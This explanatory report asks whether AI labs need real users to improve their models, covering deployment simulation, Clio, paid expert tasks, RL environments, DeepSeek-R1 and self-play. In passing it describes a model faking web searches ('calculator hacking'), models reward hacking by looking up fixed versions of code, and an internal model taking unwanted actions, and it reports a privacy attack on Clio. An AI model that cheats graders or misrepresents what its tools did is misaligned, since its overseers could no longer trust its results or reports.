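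Predicting the size of each rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although it did better in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the real product. When the researchers removed those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

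Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a simulated release would have revealed it before the real one. That is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the failure was fairly common. A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, as would a comparison site.

A lab with no users could make rough versions of these forecasts from free data, though Williams and colleagues tested this only on OpenAI's models. They repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older OpenAI models. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

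Simulation is harder when a model acts on a computer, because the lab has to reproduce the files and services the model was using. OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 programming sessions by its own employees, so it needed no public users for this part of the work. A second model simulated the tools, with access to a copy of the code as it stood at the time and to records of earlier tool responses. An AI judge did no better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from real ones.

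OpenAI points out that the method could forecast any property of a model in use, not just bad behaviour. For example, a lab could estimate how many real spreadsheet requests a new model would complete. But the published work excludes business customers, the API and conversations with attached files, so it would leave out the March spreadsheet if its owner had uploaded it.

### How Clio summarises conversations

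Labs also want to know what people use their models for, without having staff read millions of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for this, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in six steps:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and records features such as its language and length. It also describes the request in general terms, leaving out personal details.
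2. A program converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. Clio drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group, along with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary could identify a person or a small organisation.
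6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to specific tasks.

Clio might summarise the conversation about the March orders as "fix a spreadsheet formula that calculates a monthly total" and group it under "correct and improve spreadsheet formulas". Staff would learn that many people need help with formulas, but probably not that midnight on 31 March caused this error. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that protecting privacy limits how much detail Clio can show, and that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour.

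To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. For artificial conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%. These tests were probably easier than real use, because Clio had the list of subjects in advance and artificial conversations tend to be tidier. But people who checked 200 summaries of real conversations found 96% accurate.

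Anthropic used 5,000 real conversations to test whether private information remained in its summaries. An AI model found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the descriptions from the first step, and none of the final summaries. In a separate test, the model judged 98% of the examples correctly.

Clio is also cheap. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, and a sample that size is large enough for most purposes. If a tenth of all conversations are about building apps, an estimate from 100,000 random conversations would typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points (√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100,000)). A lab with a small fraction of ChatGPT's traffic can therefore measure common uses almost as precisely as OpenAI can.

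A lab that studies its own usage data is measuring its own users, who may differ from other people. When Anthropic ran Clio on WildChat, it found many requests for image-generation prompts, which were not among the main uses of Claude. A lab that relied on WildChat would get a distorted picture of its customers' needs.

### Stronger privacy guarantees

Clio's protections depend on several models each following their instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an attacker could defeat these protections. Using their own copy of Clio, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of artificial medical conversations and almost never recovered a wrong one. Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and said it was exploring better filters and access restrictions.

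The question became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude's users through the system. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the first groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Testers hired to audit the system could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they have in mind.

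Google researchers have designed an alternative that uses differential privacy, the mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect a result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, add random noise when they form the groups and again when they count the conversations in each. For a sample of conversations in each group, a model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and the program adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from the most common keywords alone, without seeing any conversation. The privacy costs add up:

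total ε = ε for grouping + ε for group sizes + ε for keywords

The guarantee holds even if the models ignore their instructions, and Clio has no such guarantee. But the summaries can contain only what the keywords express. One way to make the keyword list is to collect terms from private conversations and keep only those that appear in many conversations, which would probably remove "midnight".

### What people use chatbots for

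Programming was the most common use in Anthropic's first published analysis, which covered a million conversations with Claude in 2024. Building web and mobile apps alone accounted for more than 10%. Categories covering writing, research and education each made up 6 to 10%. Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people do with Claude. In the September 2025 edition, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations in the Claude app.

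People used ChatGPT for quite different things. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, also from September 2025, found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Nearly 80% of conversations were for practical guidance, looking for information or writing, while only 4.2% of messages were about programming. The two companies classify conversations differently, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it. The shares have probably changed since programming agents became popular.

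### Do usage patterns steer research?

Usage statistics did not determine what OpenAI and Anthropic worked on in 2025. Their usage was very different, yet both put great effort into programming, even though few of ChatGPT's messages were about it. Labs have other reasons to choose programming. Companies pay well for it, automatic tests can score the results, and a model that programs well can speed up the lab's own research.

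Some labs have tied their training to how people use their models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said it had focused somewhat less on math and programming competitions and more on tasks that reflect how businesses use its models. Cursor chose its mix of simulated training tasks to match the most common uses of its editor. In both cases, the most common uses were also what customers paid for. Anthropic could have learned what businesses wanted from a sales team, without analyzing conversations, so these examples don't show how much usage data, rather than revenue, influenced training.

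Personal advice is a better test, because people who ask ChatGPT about their relationships or their health often pay nothing. OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o episode how common such requests were. Revenue is a less likely explanation for its work with physicians on difficult conversations, although bad publicity may also have played a part. But this work makes a model safer and more reliable in conversations it can already have, rather than extending frontier capability.

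Publicly reported failures have also influenced what labs measure. To choose the categories for *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues started from posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They added public lists of failures and school-level exams, then wrote new questions. The public helped Google decide what to test, but a lab without any users could have read the same posts. Kelly and colleagues do not report that the results changed how any model was trained. Sheahan writes that the failures OpenAI's judges find can reveal gaps in research, but does not name a project that began this way.

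The best-documented case of an observed failure leading to a change in training came from internal use, not public deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. Employees using it saw it take unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training the model to remember them helped it stick to what users wanted for longer.

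That improvement may well contribute to frontier capability, since a model that doesn't retain its instructions can't be trusted with several days of work. But the improvement came from limited use inside the company. The same model disproved the well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics before the public could use it.

There is therefore little evidence that usage statistics directly influence frontier research. The influence could be larger than it looks, because labs rarely explain why they start a project and have little reason to publish what they learn about their customers' needs. To measure it, a lab would have to compare the projects it chose with those it would have chosen from sales figures, public complaints and its researchers' ideas alone.

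### Do products hold research back?

Products can also take people and computing power away from research, and some senior researchers have complained about this. Jan Leike, who led work on controlling future AI systems at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Leike's team had struggled to get enough computing power. Leike was complaining about safety research, but work on new capabilities that won't produce results for years competes for the same processors.

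Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, went further and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company planned to build no product before superintelligence, so that product cycles wouldn't distract its researchers. But in November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, partly because engineers in other fields have made their systems safer by learning from failures in use.

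Claude Code's problems in 2026 are a milder example of the conflict. Two of the three changes limited how much the model reasoned or wrote, to make the product faster or less wordy, and both made its work worse. Anthropic reversed them within weeks, so the main effects were lost engineering time and frustrated customers.

Anthropic is the most useful case of a delayed product. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research and did not release it until March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. OpenAI gained a lead in consumer users that Anthropic has never closed. Anthropic still reached the frontier, as Claude Fable 5.2's lead in Arena's coding ranking shows. But it had more than three years after that first release to learn from its own users, and it could watch how people used ChatGPT in the meantime. Its case therefore shows that a lab can recover from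 a late start, but not that it could have reached the frontier without users.

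## Can paid experts and purpose-built practice environments replace users?

A lab with no users could buy much of what users supply. Dozens of companies now sell tasks, worked answers and professional judgement for training AI models. Their biggest customers include OpenAI and Google, which already have hundreds of millions of users each.

### What labs buy

The simplest products a lab can buy are demonstrations for a model to imitate and comparisons between pairs of answers. For the March spreadsheet, a lab might pay an accountant to write a formula that runs up to the start of 1 April, or to choose, from two of the model's formulas, the one that includes all 31 days.

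Because a comparison doesn't show why one answer was better, labs also buy rubrics, each listing what a good answer to one request should contain. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article in The Verge, describes one from a medical test that OpenAI released. It has 19 criteria for answering a question about an unresponsive neighbour, including advice to check for a pulse and find a defibrillator. Rubric writers say that one can take ten hours or more, and people in the industry say that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands for a training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would keep 500 people busy full-time for a year.

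The fastest-growing product is probably the RL environment, a simulated workplace where a model can practise. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group. They explain that the environment determines which actions the model can take and what effects they have. Each task adds a request and a grader that scores the result.

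| Environment | Task | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A code repository, with tools to edit and run the program | Fix a bug | Runs the tests that failed before |
| A copy of Airbnb with invented listings | Find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on given dates | Checks the final answer |
| A copy of a Bloomberg terminal, which displays financial data | Work out five-year growth rates for a list of companies | Compares the figures with the correct ones |
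| A copy of Excel | Make a pivot table of revenue by region | Compares the table with a reference solution |

A code repository often supports only one task, while one copy of Excel can support hundreds. But repositories are cheap to set up, and GitHub holds a huge public record of programmers fixing bugs. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench turns this record into tasks. From 450,000 proposed code changes, SWE-rebench selected those that solved a well-described problem and also changed the tests. A program then rebuilt each project and kept the task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. Fewer than 5% of the proposed changes met these conditions, leaving 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

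A lab can collect programming tasks without users, because programmers have already published both the problems and ways to check the solutions. Most other professions don't publish this kind of material. Accountants, for example, don't publish their clients' books with the errors marked, so a lab has to pay someone to create the tasks.

### Why difficulty matters

A task is useful for reinforcement learning only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. As in Cursor's simulated sessions, the training program compares attempts at the same task. GRPO, a widely used method that SemiAnalysis explains, subtracts the average score from each attempt's score to get a relative score. Suppose the model tries a task 64 times, earning 1 for each success and 0 for each failure.

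| Successes | Average score | Relative score of a success | Relative score of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | +0.98 | −0.02 |
| 16 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 45 | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | – |

If every attempt at a task fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the relative scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A single success among failures is enough for training to make the successful approach more likely. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) but only 28% in 16.

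This fits what labs ask for. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A 0% pass rate may also mean that the task is impossible, so a second expert has to solve it without seeing the answer. One person suggested keeping a mix of tasks, including some at 0% that might become learnable later, and discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

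Most user requests are too easy to teach a strong model much, but a lab with many users can be selective. If one in 1,000 conversations (a guess) contained a task of the right difficulty, a lab with 300 million conversations a day would get 300,000 such tasks daily. Most would come without a grader, however, and graders are a large part of what labs pay experts to write.

### What a billion dollars buys

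Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, though especially complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, but one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as deals that let the seller supply other labs. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

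Labs also have to pay for the computing power to train on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this cost as

500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 training runs = $2,400

This forecast comes from Mechanize, a company that sells expensive environments and was arguing that cheap ones waste computing power. Its estimate also used the price customers paid for a model's output. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, put the cost of training on a hard software task at between $10 and $1,000. He thought many tasks would need fewer tokens, and that customers may pay three times what the computing costs the lab. The table uses Mechanize's estimate and $100, a rough midpoint of Greenblatt's range.

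| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Training cost at $2,400 each | Training cost at $100 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion | $500 million |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion | $50 million |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $120 million | $5 million |

The Decoder reports that OpenAI, which had far more computing power than Anthropic in 2025, planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. If Mechanize is right, training on five million cheap tasks would take more than a third of even that budget, so a lab would do better to buy fewer and better ones. If Greenblatt is closer, labs can easily afford to train on all the tasks they buy, and good tasks are scarcer than the computing power to train on them.

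Exclusivity would also reduce the number of tasks a lab could buy. If $2,000 is the price of a task that the seller can offer to other labs, and an exclusive task costs 4.5 times as much, a billion dollars buys only about 110,000 exclusive tasks. Copies of websites would take up little of the budget. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, and at $20,000 each, 300 would cost $6 million. A lab can reuse the copies for later models.

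Whether data costs more than computing depends on which expenses are compared. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that expert data costs more than the additional computing power for post-training. Barber and Denain find that spending on environments is much smaller than a lab's whole research computing budget.

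### The market in 2026

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals to write tasks and judge models' work. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue, roughly $560 million, came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

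Mercor's gross revenue includes the money it passes on to its experts. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the documents, puts that share at about two-thirds. Gross revenue is the better measure of what labs are willing to pay for expert work, though investors may care more about the remaining third.

In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York start-up whose team had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for models to practise on. According to Riley (2026) in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argued that models can now learn almost any task that someone can clearly define and score, and that environments have become the constraint. Foody had a commercial interest in making this argument, because he had just bought a maker of environments. In November Mercor raised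 $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*.

Other companies' figures are less certain.

| Company | Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor | More than $2 billion a year in June 2026, from one month's revenue × 12 | Its chief executive |
| Mercor | $3 billion a year in October 2026, on the same basis | Estimate by the research firm Sacra |
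| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion a year in 2026, up from $550 million in January | Two people familiar with its finances, in The Information |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion in 2024 | Press reports |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024, or more than $1.4 billion | Press reports; Kourabi and Patel |
| Snorkel AI | Valued at $3.5 billion in September 2026 | Funding round |

Surge is privately owned and has never raised outside capital. It can draw on more than a million people, according to Contrary Research, and has contracts with most of the leading labs. Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

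*Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates by investors and insiders that labs spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, most of it from about five companies. That looks high compared with the sellers' known revenues. Mercor took in about $360 million that year, and Scale reportedly expected $2 billion, so Surge and dozens of smaller firms would have had to account for most of the rest.

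China's market is much smaller. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* reports that one Chinese supplier was valued at $1 billion with only $30 million in orders. But Chinese labs can also buy abroad. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to environments greatly improved both companies' models. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

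### What paid experts do better than users

A lab that commissions tasks can choose what its model practises. It can ask accountants to create a year of ledgers with hidden errors and then write a grader for the accounts the model reconstructs. Few customers would hand such a job to a model they expect to fail, so the hardest tasks are probably rare in conversation logs. Users may bring these tasks in large numbers only after the model can already do them.

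The lab can also buy the right to train on the work it commissions, so it doesn't have to wait for a law firm to opt in under commercial terms. It can ask for work about invented clients, which avoids most of the privacy problems. The grader also doesn't lose patience or thank the model for a wrong answer, as a user might.

Models have improved greatly through this kind of training. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so the gains over 18 months came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI measures some of the results with GDPval, a test of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. It created the test with professionals who averaged 14 years' experience. One task is to file a tax return for a fictitious person. By January 2026, the best model's work was at least as good as a human expert's in about 71% of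 comparisons.

This comes close to what Narayanan said would persuade him, a real-world skill developed mostly inside the lab. But OpenAI has never published how much of the improvement came from paid experts and how much from users. GDPval tasks also come with a clear request and all the necessary documents, which accountants rarely get from their clients.

### Where built environments go wrong

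A copy of a program may not behave like the original. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many developers have AI write a buggy website, and that a great many environments are useless as a result. Suppose that a copy of Excel treats "31 March" as the whole day instead of midnight at its start. The formula that gave the user the wrong total would give the right one in the copy, and the model would be rewarded for it. Training would then make the model more likely to repeat the mistake in the real Excel. Users of the real program who check their totals would expose the mistake at once.

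The grader can be wrong even if the copy is perfect. If the order sheets contain dates but no times, the faulty formula passes every test. Models may also cheat, which is known as reward hacking, for example by looking up a later version of the program that contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said this takes "many many iterations". Models have become less prone to cheating over the past year, but it remains a top concern.

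Faulty tasks are expensive at this scale. If a tenth of 500,000 tasks were faulty (a guess), a lab would spend $100 million buying them at $2,000 each and, by Mechanize's estimate, another $120 million training on them. The model would learn nothing from some of them and would learn to cheat from others.

One of the founders said that checking quality is harder than finding experts. A lab or its supplier must make sure that contractors do the work themselves instead of asking a chatbot. Otherwise, the lab may be paying expert rates for another model's answers. The difficulty of checking quality limits how quickly the supply of good tasks can grow, and one founder said it was the main thing holding back the company's revenue.

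Buying from outside suppliers also reveals what a lab is working on. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a data breach in spring 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Some labs are building their own data teams, partly to keep their priorities secret and to avoid paying suppliers' margins.

### The jobs nobody has built yet

Labs and their suppliers have concentrated on work that is valuable and easy to check. Software is the largest field, followed by finance and consulting. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* shows how much this may leave out. It matched 29 public or partly public tests with an official list of American occupations, and counted a task as covered if at least five test questions resembled it. Only 924 of 18,797 tasks were covered, and 208 of 923 occupations had at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90%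 of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

Mercor sells evaluations that would fill these gaps, and its method probably makes the gaps look larger than they are. It limited the number of tests in each field and left out tests that the best models had already mastered. Tests also differ from training environments, and labs may own private environments for jobs that no public test covers. Much of the uncovered work is physical, so chatbot users wouldn't provide data on it either.

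Within office work, the tests cover many of a lawyer's tasks but barely any of a legal secretary's or court clerk's, although AI could affect those jobs just as much. A lab would have to decide that court clerks were worth a contract before it learned much about their work, whereas a clerk who uses ChatGPT shows OpenAI that work without being asked. Public use therefore has an advantage in the many smaller occupations that nobody has yet thought worth simulating.

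Even within a well-covered profession, much depends on how a particular firm works. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that a model needs to know a company's systems, policies and standards as well as how to do the job in general, and that the clearest picture of valuable work "lives inside enterprises". Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about unwritten knowledge, although Foody is advertising a service to those enterprises.

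Mercor builds tests from a customer's actual workflows, and Foody writes that what the company learns from enterprises also helps it serve labs. A lab could therefore learn about a bank's procedures even if the bank's employees never used the lab's chatbot. But the bank would hire Mercor because it wanted to use AI agents, so this source of knowledge still grows as more businesses adopt AI.

### Using users to design the tasks

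A researcher at one of the newer labs told Barber and Denain that people who create tasks need to know "how people are actually using these tools". Another suggested that a very heavy user of Claude Code may understand the limits of current models better than an AI researcher does. A lab without a product could hire such users, since their experience with a rival's model would be almost as useful as experience with its own. The lab would still depend on public use of AI, but not of its own models.

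A lab with a product can get this knowledge from its own users and then pay experts to make it suitable for training. Cursor builds training tasks from its users' data and has pointed out that its users produce exactly the kind of data labs pay for.

Google could go further than most labs because it owns the real Sheets, Docs and Gmail and doesn't need to buy copies. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that Google's product managers could see how hundreds of millions of people use these programs, but that internal politics had so far kept the company from training Gemini on that behaviour. Other labs can form partnerships with software companies that know their own products' quirks, as OpenAI has with Shopify and Stripe on shopping and Anthropic has with Benchling on biology. But Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site, and Google has made it harder to collect data from Gmail for building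 a copy.

### What the spending shows about user data

Companies with huge numbers of users still buy training data, which is good evidence that user data leaves important gaps. OpenAI and Google are among the biggest buyers of expert tasks, and they would have little reason to pay $2,000 for a task if users' conversations could do the same job. Meta, which has billions of users across its apps, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in 2025, as The Information reported. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive in that deal, so data was only part of what it wanted.

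The amounts suggest that labs buy expert work mainly for its quality. If Mercor's experts earn $80 an hour on average (a guess), its revenue in the first half of 2026 paid for about five million hours of work, or 28,000 hours a day. That is tiny compared with 300 million daily conversations. Labs evidently don't expect more conversations to provide what they buy from Mercor, which is difficult work that can be scored reliably.

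High spending on experts doesn't show that user data has little value, though. Labs get conversations as a by-product of serving customers, so they would spend little on them however useful they were. User data could even lead labs to buy more expert work, if it makes that work more valuable by helping them choose the right tasks.

Comparing labs with different numbers of users would be more revealing. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic, although OpenAI has far more users. This counts against the idea that a large user base lets a lab avoid paying experts, but OpenAI also has more money and more projects that need data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. It would be more useful to compare the share of each lab's budget that goes to expert data, but neither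 company publishes that figure.

Kang sees the rising spending as a sign that models don't generalise well. If they did, he told The Verge, labs would need less human data as their models improved, but instead they are buying more datasets for increasingly specific uses. If he is right, that would support Narayanan's side of the argument about transfer, because a lab would need new data for each kind of work. But spending would also rise if models learned more from each task than before, or if labs had more computing power to train with. Greenblatt argued in 2025 that better environments had already driven a substantial part of recent progress. On that view, labs must keep improving their environments just to maintain the usual pace.

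## Can models generate the training signal themselves?

Once an accountant has written a spreadsheet task and its grader, a lab can have its model attempt the task thousands of times and pay only for the computing. For some tasks, a program can work out the right answer by itself, so the lab doesn't need the accountant. A score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion is called a verifiable reward.

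### Learning from an automatic check

For the March total, a program generates an order sheet that includes some orders from the afternoon of 31 March and calculates the right total. The model tries the task 16 times, choosing its words partly at random so that its reasoning varies. The program gives each formula 1 point if its total is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training favours the attempts that score above average. If the model checks the last day of the month in a few attempts, and those attempts succeed more often, training makes this check more common without anyone having to explain the midnight problem to the model.

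DeepSeek compared attempts with the GRPO method, in a version that also divides by how widely the scores vary:

relative score = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If 12 succeed, each success gets +0.58. A success on the harder problem therefore counts almost seven times as much as one on the easier problem.

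### How little DeepSeek-R1 took from users

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known early model that learned to reason this way. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from a pretrained model, without showing it any worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to the right answer and the right format.

Training took 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average score of human competitors. The model also began to write longer reasoning, check its own work and try other approaches, although the reward didn't depend on any of this.

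DeepSeek then built R1 itself, using these problems and requests for reinforcement learning:

| Type | Number | Where they came from | How DeepSeek scored the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exams and competitions | Comparison with the known answer |
| Programming | 17,000, plus 8,000 bug fixes | Programming contests and GitHub | Automatic tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions | Comparison with the right option |
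| Logic | 15,000 | Puzzles from the web or generated by programs | Automatic check |
| General requests | 66,000 | Public datasets and users who had agreed to share their data | A scoring model |

Users' data appears only in the last row, mixed with public data. DeepSeek used the scoring model's preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. It had also tested prototypes on Arena, so it got some reactions from the public.

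R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek had people rewrite some of its reasoning in a more natural style, used a model to produce thousands more examples, and trained on them. The next version followed instructions much better, but its AIME score fell to 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. More reinforcement learning brought the score back up, and the final R1 reached 79.8%.

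DeepSeek concludes that strong reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, not on large-scale human annotation. But R1 still relied heavily on people's work. Its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek thinks this is why the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

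### Proofs that a computer can check

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to check them. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open mathematical problems from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

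Later that month, OpenAI announced two more famous results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Its AI proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how slow certain computations must be, which hundreds of papers rely on. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI obtained the first proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day.

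Anthropic's progress was just as fast. In August, it described an unreleased Claude model that could not resolve the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about prime numbers, but proved something else along the way. In November, the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis itself. The day after Alpöge released the proof, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. No person could check that by hand, but *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the proof's more than 175,000 Lean modules passed formal checks, including two independent verifiers.

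The labs have revealed much less about how they trained these models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but does not describe the model's training. Anthropic does not seem to have published training details either. A lab could easily use Lean to reward correct proofs, and one would expect results like these if it did. But the results don't show that the labs trained these models without user data.

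One dispute raises that question directly. In September, OpenAI's unreleased model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), he says OpenAI did not answer the question about training but replied that the model did not look up user data.

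*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied accessing the mathematicians' private data but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models. There is no evidence that their drafts contributed to the proof. If they did, data from a few expert users would have been more useful to OpenAI than millions of ordinary conversations.

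Labs do not need users to supply hard math problems. OpenAI's model failed to produce a result on about 3,600 of the problems it tried, and Lean can automatically check a proposed proof for any of them that someone can state in it.

### Models that set their own problems

In most fields, a fixed collection of problems eventually becomes too easy. One remedy is self-play, in which one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several such systems. One of them, R-Zero, rewards the problem-setter when the solver is uncertain, and penalises it for repeating itself. A simple reward of this kind is

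setter's reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A problem that the solver always or never gets right earns 0, and one that it gets right half the time earns 1. The setter therefore has to find harder problems as the solver improves.

The system also needs a way to check which answers are right. Absolute Zero sets tasks about computer programs, so it can check answers by running the programs. Agent0 treats the solver's most common answer as correct, which works only if the solver is usually right. If 10 of 16 formulas leave out 31 March in the same way, training rewards those ten and penalises the six correct ones. SPICE takes its questions and answers from documents, which add knowledge the model may lack. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most work on self-play stays with code and mathematics, where reliable checks exist.

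*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) takes the idea much further, starting with two models whose weights are random. One writes small programs, a computer runs them, and the other learns to predict the output byte by byte. The first model is rewarded for output that the second can only just learn to predict. Neither trains on any natural data, yet the second model's predictions on several natural datasets improved steadily as training used more computing power.

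This suggests that some very general patterns carry over from programs to the outside world. But the work is a proof of concept, and a model trained only this way could not know how Excel treats dates or what an accountant means by "March sales".

### Building environments automatically

Models can also build the simulated workplaces that labs otherwise buy. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that assembles each environment from reusable parts, which cover the intent, the rules, the data and the server. If a task needs a tool that the simulated application lacks, the program repairs the part, and other environments can use the repaired version. The program assembled 5,465 environments across 223 applications. One round of repairs raised the share of environments with a solvable task from 71.6% to 88.3%.

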